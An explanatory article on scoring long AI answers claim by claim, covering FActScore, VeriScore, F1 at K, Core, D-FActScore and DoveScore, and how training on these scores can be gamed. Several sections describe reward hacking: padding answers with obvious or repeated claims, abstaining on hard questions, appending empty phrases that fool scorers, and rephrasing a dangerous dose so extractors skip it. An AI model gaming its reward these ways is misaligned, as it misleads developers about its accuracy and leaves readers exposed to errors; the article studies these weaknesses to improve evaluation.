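# Scoring long AI answers from claim-by-claim verdicts, and what the scores reward

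## How a long answer is scored claim by claim

Claim-by-claim scoring is a way to judge long answers written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A checker (usually another language model with a search engine) splits the answer into short statements, looks for evidence on each, and marks each as supported or not. A formula then combines the marks into one number. Developers use the number to compare models, and some also use it to train them. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same two answers differently, and training pushes a model toward the kind of answer that its formula scores higher.

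Claim-by-claim scoring is useful because a reader who can't tell whether a hundred-page report on monetary policy is sound can often still look up one sentence of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses the same difficulty by proposing that two AI systems argue over an answer until the dispute comes down to a single statement that a human can judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Claim checking is cruder than debate because no opponent picks out the decisive statement, so the checker goes through every claim and gives each a yes-or-no verdict.

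Splitting a report into claims makes checking possible, but some claims are still hard to check. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), annotators audited the logs of AI research agents and needed only 10 to 20 seconds per action or claim. There were about 8,800 of these, so one pass still took 25 to 50 hours. Claims in scientific reports are much harder to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues note in *DeepFact* (2026) that one claim can take hours to verify and one report may hold hundreds. Unaided PhD-level specialists, working on reports in their own fields, got only 60.8% of the hidden test claims right.

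### Extract, search, verify

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what paracetamol is and how much an adult can take. The invented answer below contains eight claims, two of them wrong.

| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acetaminophen is another name for paracetamol. | supported |
| 2 | Paracetamol relieves pain. | supported |
| 3 | Paracetamol lowers fever. | supported |
| 4 | Many countries sell paracetamol without a prescription. | supported |
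| 5 | The maximum adult dose of paracetamol is 8 grams in 24 hours. | unsupported (the usual limit is 4 grams) |
| 6 | An overdose of paracetamol can damage the liver. | supported |
| 7 | Many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol. | supported |
| 8 | The paracetamol brand Tylenol went on sale in 1965. | unsupported (it was 1955) |

Claim 5 could put a reader in hospital. Claim 8 would hardly matter to anyone outside a pub quiz.

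*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline as extracting the claims, retrieving evidence for each, and verifying each against its evidence. Extraction requires judgment. The original text probably read "it relieves pain and lowers fever", so the extractor has to replace "it" with the name of the drug and decide whether this is one claim or two. Counting it as one would lower the share of supported claims from six out of eight (75%) to five out of seven (71%) without any change in the text.

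Extraction also requires a rule for what to leave out. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps only claims that outside evidence could confirm or refute, so it skips opinions, fiction and advice. This rule is sensible because some statements, such as metaphors, can't be checked. But if the answer had phrased claim 5 as an instruction ("take up to 8 grams a day"), a strict reading of the rule would leave the most dangerous sentence out of the count.

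In the second step, the checker typically searches the web for evidence on each claim, or looks in a fixed source such as Wikipedia. In the third step, it compares the claim with the evidence. Song and colleagues began with three verdicts (supported, contradicted, inconclusive) but found so few contradictions that they merged the last two into "unsupported". An unsupported claim may therefore be false, or it may be true but the search found no useful evidence.

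Verdicts can be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, reports that an automatic grader and human checkers agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. When OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

Scoring answers this way is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues found that a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so scoring it takes 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. These 60 steps take about 100 seconds. That is a nuisance for a benchmark but a serious obstacle for training, which may need scores for many thousands of answers. Newer systems such as *EAVer* (2026) save work by grouping related claims and reusing evidence.

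### Three rules, three rankings

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns verdicts into a score. T is the number of claims in an answer, and S is the number of supported claims. The long answer above has T = 8 and S = 6. A shorter, vaguer answer might be: "Paracetamol relieves pain and lowers fever. The brand Tylenol dates from the 1960s." This answer has T = 3 and S = 2, and its only error is the trivial one about Tylenol's date.

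The simplest rule scores an answer by the share of its claims that are correct, S divided by T. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made this a standard measure. An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to an answer with no errors and 0 to any other. A third kind of rule weights errors by severity; here, for illustration, the wrong dose counts as ten unsupported claims.

| Rule | Long answer | Short answer | Which is better? |
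|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 | long |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Grave error counts tenfold | 6/17 = 0.35 | 2/3 = 0.67 | short |

Every row uses the same verdicts. The last row gives the wrong dose a weight of 10, but any weight above 2 would also put the short answer ahead.

Something similar can happen with real models. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, the reasoning model o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). Gaps this small could be noise, and only the first measure includes minor errors.

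OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to the new model making more claims per answer. For example, if each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with eight claims is free of errors about 66% of the time, and one with sixteen claims only about 44%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, reports both whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged.

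### Precision, recall and the harmonic mean

Deleting the Tylenol sentence from the short answer leaves two claims, both supported, so the answer scores a perfect 1 under all three rules. The reader learns that paracetamol relieves pain and lowers fever, but not how much to take.

In information retrieval, precision is the share of what a system returns that is right, and recall is the share of what it should return that it does return. For a long answer, factual precision is S divided by T. Measuring factual recall requires a standard for what a full answer would contain. Suppose a pharmacist lists ten facts that belong in a good answer, and the list includes all six of the long answer's supported claims and both claims from the two-claim answer. The long answer's recall is then 0.6, and the two-claim answer's is 0.2. Where no such list exists, a measure like Song and colleagues' F1 at K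 uses a target number of claims, K, instead.

The usual way of merging precision P and recall R is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. The two-claim answer has P = 1 and R = 0.2, so an ordinary average would give it 0.60, not far below the long answer's 0.675. The harmonic mean gives it 0.33 and the long answer 0.67, so perfect precision can't make up for saying almost nothing. But the long answer now scores much higher despite its wrong dose, because recall penalizes answers that say too little and doesn't account for how serious an error is.

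### Averaging over answers or pooling claims

A model's overall score can be calculated from its answers in two ways. One is to score each answer and average the scores, as Min and colleagues do after excluding questions the model declined to answer. The other is to pool the claims from all the answers and calculate the share that are supported. Averaging weights every question equally, whereas long answers dominate a pooled score because they contain more claims.

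Suppose models X and Y each answer an easy question and a hard one. X makes 2 claims on the easy question, both supported, and 20 on the hard one, 10 of them supported. Y makes 20 claims on the easy question, 16 of them supported, and 2 on the hard one, 1 of them supported. If we average the share of supported claims over answers, X scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.65. If we pool all the claims, X scores 12/22, or 0.55, and Y scores 17/22, or 0.77. Y has the higher pooled score, even though it was less precise than X on the easy question and no better on the hard one, because 20 of its 22 claims were on the easy question.

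The distinction also applies in training, which generally scores each answer separately. Under the share-correct rule, one wrong claim lowers the score by half in an answer with two claims, but by only a twentieth in an answer with twenty.

### From a score to a trained model

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to train on a score. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The process then repeats with new answers.

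Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the group is the three paracetamol answers. Under the share-correct rule, only the two-claim answer scores above average, so the model learns to write less. Under the harmonic mean, only the long answer does, so the model learns to write longer answers like that one, even though it contains a dangerous dose. If the group were just the long answer and the three-claim answer, an all-or-nothing score would give both 0, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

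Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or a scoring rule marks one answer as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. A developer can build these pairs from claim-by-claim scores by matching a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Standard DPO uses only the order of the scores, so it treats a pair scored 0.75 and 0.67 the same as a pair scored 1 and 0.

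Most of these methods include a brake. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and subtracts a penalty for moving away from it, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

average score − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same texts differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO has a similar penalty built into its formula. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that the penalty helps stabilize training when the reward is noisy or flawed. It limits how far training on a flawed score can change the model, but it doesn't fix the score.

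### When the measurement becomes the target

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which is what developers want, from the proxy reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that score higher on the proxy but worse on the true objective. It is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat, because the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they score high.

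A rule can therefore work well enough for comparing models but poorly for training them. Models not trained on the share of correct claims seldom answer a medical question with two bland sentences, so a benchmark rarely exposes that flaw in the rule. Training on the rule makes such answers common. Wang and colleagues describe how the proxy and real quality tend to rise together early on, then diverge as stronger optimization pushes the model toward unusual outputs. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), reviewing earlier work, adds that the gap widens with optimization pressure and that a model will neglect qualities the score leaves out.

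The steps before aggregation are open to the same pressure. If the extractor skips instructions, rewording claim 5 as "take up to 8 grams a day" removes an unsupported claim from T and raises the share correct from 6/8 to 6/7, though the dose is just as dangerous. An evaluation with the same extractor would count the change as an improvement. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses one three-step pipeline both to build the training data and to evaluate the finished models, but the evaluation uses a different verifier, which lowers the risk that a mistaken verdict will go unnoticed in both stages.

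## Precision: the share of claims that are correct

Factual precision, S divided by T, is the simplest aggregation rule. An answer scores higher if it contains more true claims or fewer doubtful ones, and a fact worth knowing counts the same as one nobody would ask about. These two properties cause most of the problems with precision.

### FActScore's definition

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies. They asked language models for a "bio" of each of 183 people, split the biographies into claims, and had annotators check the claims against English Wikipedia. For a single answer y, the score is

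f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

and for a model M it is

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

Averaging precision over only the prompts a model answers can favor models that decline more often. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model that almost never declined, scored 42.5%. If each refusal counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink by about half. Zero is too harsh for an honest refusal, which misleads nobody. But leaving refusals out means that a model can decline questions about obscure people without penalty, and those questions can lower its score substantially. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the best-known people to 16% on the most obscure.

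Annotators could also mark a claim as irrelevant to the person. The published figures add up only if these claims count toward T, so irrelevant claims also lower the score.

Min and colleagues warn that a model may score higher by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts, so they recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score. In their test on another 500 people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 declined less often (12% against 16%) and made more claims per biography (61 against 37). Someone who wanted to learn about these people would much prefer GPT-4, but FActScore alone doesn't show this difference. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes a recipe for training language models, still uses FActScore and follows the advice about claim counts. It also calculates its margins of error by resampling whole subjects rather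 than single claims, because claims about the same subject are correlated.

The released code contains a partial remedy, a length penalty that lowers the score of answers with fewer claims than a threshold called gamma. The default threshold is 10, according to a copy of the documentation in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the penalty as optional and explains that without it, an answer consisting of one correct fact scores 100% and beats an answer with hundreds of facts, 99% of them right.

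The penalty would lower the score of the two-claim paracetamol answer from the previous section, but it would not affect an answer with ten bland claims. The models that Min and colleagues tested averaged between 17 and 61 claims per biography, so the penalty would probably have changed few of their scores.

### Three assumptions

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the definition: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, but it's easy to find exceptions to each.

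The first assumption does not always hold. Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web, wrote that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would surely prove as heroic as those of the characters he played. Wikipedia contains that sentence, but as a quotation from a journalist. The annotators marked the claim as unsupported, though one could argue otherwise. When Min and colleagues looked at 30 random claims by Perplexity AI that annotators had marked as unsupported, five were subjective in this way. Still, when two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model.

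Equal weight is plainly wrong for the paracetamol answer, where the wrong dose lowers the score by an eighth, the same as the wrong year for Tylenol. Under the same assumption, leaving out even a central fact doesn't lower the score. Min and colleagues show a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision even though it never explains the central event of her life, how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

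As for a source that agrees with itself, Wikipedia's coverage of the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala includes a table with one debut-director award for the film *Kick*. The running text credits *Kick* with "various" such awards. A claim that he won several therefore has Wikipedia both for and against it. (The annotators sided with the table.)

### What "unsupported" means

A checker can mark a true claim as unsupported if it consults the wrong source. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but FActScore checks only Flaherty's page, which doesn't mention it, so it marks the claim as unsupported.

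Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 biography claims using the whole internet. FActScore's automatic verdicts matched the majority view on 70% of the claims. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, which runs a Google search on each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support, matched on 89%.

Even with a web search, the evidence found rarely refutes a claim that fails. For VeriScore, Song and colleagues had annotators compare each of 320 claims, taken from AI answers on a wide range of subjects, with up to ten search results.

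| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: no evidence for or against some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive: search results disagree | 7 | 2.2% |

VeriScore counts the claims in every row below the first as unsupported. The evidence contradicted nine of these 144 claims, so a low score on this measure mostly reflects claims that nobody could confirm.

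Some of the 135 inconclusive claims were too vague to check. One was that an unidentified systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019. In other cases, the search results supported the parts of a claim but not the connection between them. The annotators also saw only titles, links and short snippets, so a more thorough search would presumably have confirmed or refuted many of the claims.

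The meaning of "unsupported" also depends on the source. Among the 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, 13 each conflicted with a single sentence in Wikipedia. For seven more, the annotators inferred an error from what Wikipedia left out. For example, neither the page on the actress Julia Faye nor the page on the 1934 film *Cleopatra* mentions the other, so she probably wasn't in it. Three of the 30 were the annotators' own mistakes. An unsupported claim is quite likely false if it comes from a biography of someone with a good Wikipedia page, but it may well be true if it's about nicotine research and was checked with one Google search. So a FActScore of 60% and a VeriScore precision of 60% don't necessarily imply the same rate of false claims.

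### Longer answers score lower

Precision falls as answers get longer, even when nobody trains a model on precision. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words, changing only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On 140 subjects other than people, such as Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Min and colleagues had noticed that claims near the end of an answer were wrong more often than claims near the beginning.

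These small drops imply that the added material is still mostly correct. Suppose a 100-word biography has 20 claims, about 19 of them correct, and a 500-word one has 100 claims, about 90 of them correct. The 80 extra claims are right about 89.5% of the time, but they lower the score because the first 20 were more accurate. At the extreme, the rule favours an answer that contains only the model's single safest claim.

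Why does accuracy fall? Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations.

In one experiment, an early mistake did not lead to more mistakes later. Researchers put a false detail into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% correct after a false opening and 90.8% correct after the original one.

A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% correct when it followed 100 words on their early life and 92.3% correct when it followed 400. This is evidence against another possible explanation for lower precision in longer answers, that the model has more trouble keeping track of a long text.

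The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably. A test of this compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, pooling the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and career, GPT-4o's precision was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on each topic separately and 88.3% when it split 400 words between them. Other pairs of topics gave gains of up to 2.9 points. These gains are sizeable compared with the total fall of four points between the shortest and longest biographies, and tests of the other two explanations found no effect of similar size.

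The experiments cover only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and precision may fall with length at a different rate for other models. But it should fall for any writer who starts with what they know best. If model A writes twice as much as model B and scores two points lower, A may be just as accurate as B at equal length.

### Padding an answer with safe claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding safe claims instead of leaving out doubtful ones. The long paracetamol answer has six supported claims out of eight, or 75%. Adding the claims that paracetamol exists, is a medicine, eases pain, and brings down a high temperature raises the score to ten out of twelve, or 83%. Two of these additions are obvious and two paraphrase claims that were already there, so the reader learns nothing new, and the dangerous dose is still in the answer.

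In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much padding can raise precision. They wrote a few biographies full of obvious statements and a few that repeated easy facts in different words, then had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce many more from these examples. They trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write in each style. The models learned only by imitating the biographies, without FActScore as a reward. The table gives the trained models' FActScore precision with and without Core, a filter the same researchers designed against padding.

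| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher by stating the obvious than Mistral did by writing ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

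Core sits between the extractor and the verifier and decides which claims should count. It begins with a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies these might be "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". The user can write the list or have a language model write it. Core then gives each claim c a weight according to how surprising it is for someone who already knows the statements h on the list:

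w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h) over all h on the list

A trained model estimates the probability P. A claim's weight is about 0.01 if its highest probability given any one of the listed statements is 99%, and about 4.6 if that probability is 1%.

Core also compares the claims in pairs, and if one entails the other, it keeps at most one of them. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so they can't both stay. Under this rule, Core selects the set of claims with the largest total weight, which here means keeping the Apollo 11 claim. (It also requires a certain share of the selected claims to follow from the text, because extractors sometimes produce claims that don't.) The verifier checks only the selected claims, and precision is the share of them it finds supported. In the padded paracetamol answer,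 Core would ideally remove the four additions and return the score to 75%.

The weights also counter the tactic of making contradictory claims. A model that doesn't know how a coin landed could claim both heads and tails and guarantee itself a precision of 50%. Core can keep the combined claim, "heads and tails", instead of the two separate claims, and the score is then zero because the combined claim is false.

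In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did on Core.

On medical questions, scored with a checker called SAFE that uses Google, Core lowered the precision of obvious statements from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the precision of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Easy claims may have inflated the ordinary answers' original scores, or Core may have removed claims that patients would find useful; the figures are compatible with both. Core also doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with one surprising, true claim still scores 100%.

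### Empty phrases

Padding raises precision even if every verdict is right. Some text can also cause the model to give a wrong verdict. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) studied scorers that rate how faithful a summary is to its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document. Neither contains any information about the subject.

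On average, the scorers SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rated the empty phrases more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a phrase to the end of a real summary raised its rating by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting errors did. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence on the UK release date of the PlayStation 4, and 0.76 to the same sentence followed by an empty phrase.

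The phrases hardly affected the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, a general language model that the researchers simply prompted to judge faithfulness, but it tended to rely on knowledge from its training. When the researchers altered a document to contradict common knowledge, the model sometimes rated a summary that was true in the real world above one that matched the document. This happened in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for similar mistakes with unaltered documents.

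Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test FActScore, and the trick may not work on it. If the extractor finds no claim in "the document discusses", the phrase changes neither S nor T. The risk is greater for a pipeline that uses one of the four scorers as its verifier, especially in training, where a model would have thousands of chances to find such a phrase.

### How finely to cut

As the paracetamol answer showed, T depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE drew four claims from a single statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If a search confirmed only the first two, the statement would contribute two supported claims out of four. It would contribute zero out of one if the extractor kept it whole, and one out of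 one if the extractor skipped the trivial claim and the matters of opinion.

Scoring can also be inaccurate when the units are too large. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims. A checker that works sentence by sentence must either give those sentences no credit or use a label like "partly supported", which people apply inconsistently. But some statements lose their point when an extractor splits them. Song and colleagues give the example that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. The interesting part is the link between the impeachment and the later norm, which no smaller claim contains.

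VeriScore therefore allows longer claims and keeps the details that identify who or what each one is about. Song and colleagues asked three people to compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content. The raters chose VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 comparisons, but the test didn't measure which extractor leads to the more accurate score.

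The way an answer is split into claims can change its score. Jiang and colleagues scored the same biographies with FActScore's extractor and with another that makes smaller claims. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored almost the same with both (54.0% and 53.9%), but the ones full of obvious statements scored 83.0% with FActScore's extractor and 75.9% with the other. Evidently, two extractors that agree on normal text can disagree on strange text. This is a reason for caution about training, since training can make a model's text strange.

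Changing the whole pipeline has larger effects. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced FActScore's commercial models with open ones and rescored biographies written by ten language models. The table shows the top four, with their scores from the two versions of FActScore that Min and colleagues published.

| Model | FActScore, ChatGPT as verifier | FActScore, LLaMA-based verifier | OpenFActScore |
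|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |

The same GPT-4 biographies score 23 points lower in the last column than in the first. The two FActScore columns share an extractor, so the 13-point gap between them comes from the verifier. OpenFActScore changes both the extractor and the verifier, so the table can't show how much each change affects the score.

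Eight of the ten models keep the same rank throughout, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT swap places only in the middle column, so Lage and Ostermann are almost right that the ranking stays the same. The correlation between OpenFActScore and either older version is above 0.99. Precision scores from one pipeline are therefore a decent guide to which model is more accurate, at least when the gaps are large, but a score such as "60% factual" means little without knowing which extractor and verifier produced it.

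### True claims that mislead together

Even when the right claims are counted and checked correctly, a text made up entirely of true claims can still be false as a whole. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia covers a swimmer of that name, born in 1936, and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model described a single man with the swimmer's birth and the football figure's death. Each claim is true of one of the two men, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

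To find out how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people in Wikipedia. They gave each model five passages retrieved for a name, often about different people, and asked for a biography. They also proposed a modified score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia entry that best fits the group, and checks every claim in the group against that entry alone. For Dick Hanley, either the claim about his birth or the claim about his death would fail.

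Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the biographies and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. The gaps would be much smaller for ordinary names, because these 500 were chosen for their ambiguity. But any system that writes from search results will eventually encounter namesakes, and copied sentences are the most likely to pass a claim-by-claim check.

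Besides mistaking one entity for another, an answer can link true claims incorrectly. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both claims are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. D-FActScore doesn't address this kind of error.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark around a similar problem, the order of events, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. If the outing is placed first, it looks as though Amy provoked the violence, even though the individual events are the same.

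The benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 cases based on summaries of novels and television episodes. For each case, a language model broke the correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth story in the new order. The easiest of the four difficulty levels has 80% to 90% of all pairs of events in the wrong order, and the hardest has only 5% to 15%. Human reviewers confirmed that nearly all the shuffled stories in a sample kept the original events and changed the overall meaning.

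A good scorer should rate the correct summary above the shuffled one. Zheng and colleagues report how often this happens as an AUC, where 100 means always and 50 is chance. FActScore got 50.45. AlignScore, which checks whole sentences rather than small claims, got 56.63. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the larger units helped, presumably because a sentence can preserve some of the order that is lost when claims are extracted. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text at once, got 64.23, the best result among existing methods.

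GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so a stronger one might score much higher than 64 when reading whole texts. But a stronger verifier wouldn't improve FActScore's result unless the extractor also produced claims about order, such as "Mike was violent before Amy went out with John". Every event in the shuffled story did happen, so even a perfect verifier would find them all supported and give the shuffled story the same 100% as the true one.

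Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, adds the missing check. It separates claims about events from plain descriptions and calculates

DoveScore = α × (share of event claims that are correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are correct)

where α is the proportion of claims that describe events. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A story made up only of true events, with 40% of the pairs reversed, would score 0.6 instead of 1. In practice a language model has to do the sorting, and the gain was modest. DoveScore reached 65.25, one point above GPT-4o-mini's reading of the whole text, and at the hardest level it scored 57.87, slightly below the best whole-text judge.

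## Recall: F1 at K and lists of expected facts

A biography of Mary I can have perfect precision without ever explaining how she became queen. To penalize that omission, a scorer needs some idea of what the biography should have contained, and nobody has a complete list. Thousands of true statements about Mary could belong in a biography, too many for any answer to include, and two historians who each picked the fifty most important would choose different ones.

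Scorers get around this with either a target number of supported claims or a list of expected facts for each question.

### A target number of claims

F1 at K works with a target number. Song and colleagues took it over from SAFE, the Google-based checker, and a model's VeriScore is its average F1 at K over a set of prompts. For a single answer, F1 at K is the harmonic mean of precision, S / T, and a recall R:

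R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

If S is 0, the score is 0.

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. (The VeriScore paper's printed formula for S contains a stray division by T, but the other formulas only work if S is a count.)

Recall is capped at 1 so that an answer can't offset poor precision with recall above 100%. Without the cap, an answer with 48 supported claims would have a recall of 150% when K is 32.

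The long paracetamol answer has eight claims, six of them supported, so its precision is 0.75. If K is 4, its recall is 1 and its F1 at K is 0.86. If K is 32, its recall is 6/32, or 0.19, and its F1 at K is 0.30. Song and colleagues set K to 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers, and to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long explanations.

The choice of K can also determine which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a careful answer makes ten claims, all supported, and a sprawling one makes fifty, thirty of them supported.

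| Answer | F1 at K = 10 | F1 at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (10 of 10 supported) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Sprawling (30 of 50 supported) | 0.75 | 0.73 |

### K is a judgment about length

For each kind of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. This gave a K of 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 21 for each of two collections of Reddit questions, 11 for ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and 4 for FreshQA.

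If an answer has exactly K claims, its recall and F1 at K both equal its precision. A shorter answer scores below its precision, and a longer one scores above it unless every claim is supported. VeriScore is therefore precision with a bonus for answers longer than the median model answer and a penalty for shorter ones. That median reflects how much chatbots wrote in 2024, which may differ from how much readers wanted.

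The penalty can be large. In the LongFact results, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest precision of 16 models, 90.8%, but it wrote only ten sentences per answer and its VeriScore was 64.7. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model, wrote 22 sentences per answer and scored 70.3, although more than a third of its claims were unsupported. With a small enough K, GPT-3.5 would score higher than Qwen, because its score would rise to about 95 and Qwen's couldn't exceed 78.

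*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) quotes results from the original LongFact study, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Both scores are consistent with answers of about 103 claims, 93 of them supported, which is more than the target of 64 but only about half of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that study (92.8%) but scored 73.5 at K = 64. In the *HalluLens* test, which uses Wikipedia and K = 32, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet tie at 58.5. Haiku was more precise (65% against 57%) and Sonnet had higher recall (65% against 59%), so the tie also depends on K.

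*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses K = 100 for LongFact prompts. When selecting training examples, it counts an answer as good if its F1 at 100 is above 0.75. Even an answer with no errors needs more than 60 claims to pass.

LongFact prompts have thus had targets of 32, 64, 100 and 178, partly because the extractors differ. SAFE cuts text into smaller claims than VeriScore does, so 64 SAFE claims may cover little more text than 32 VeriScore claims. Interpreting a value of K therefore requires knowing which extractor was used.

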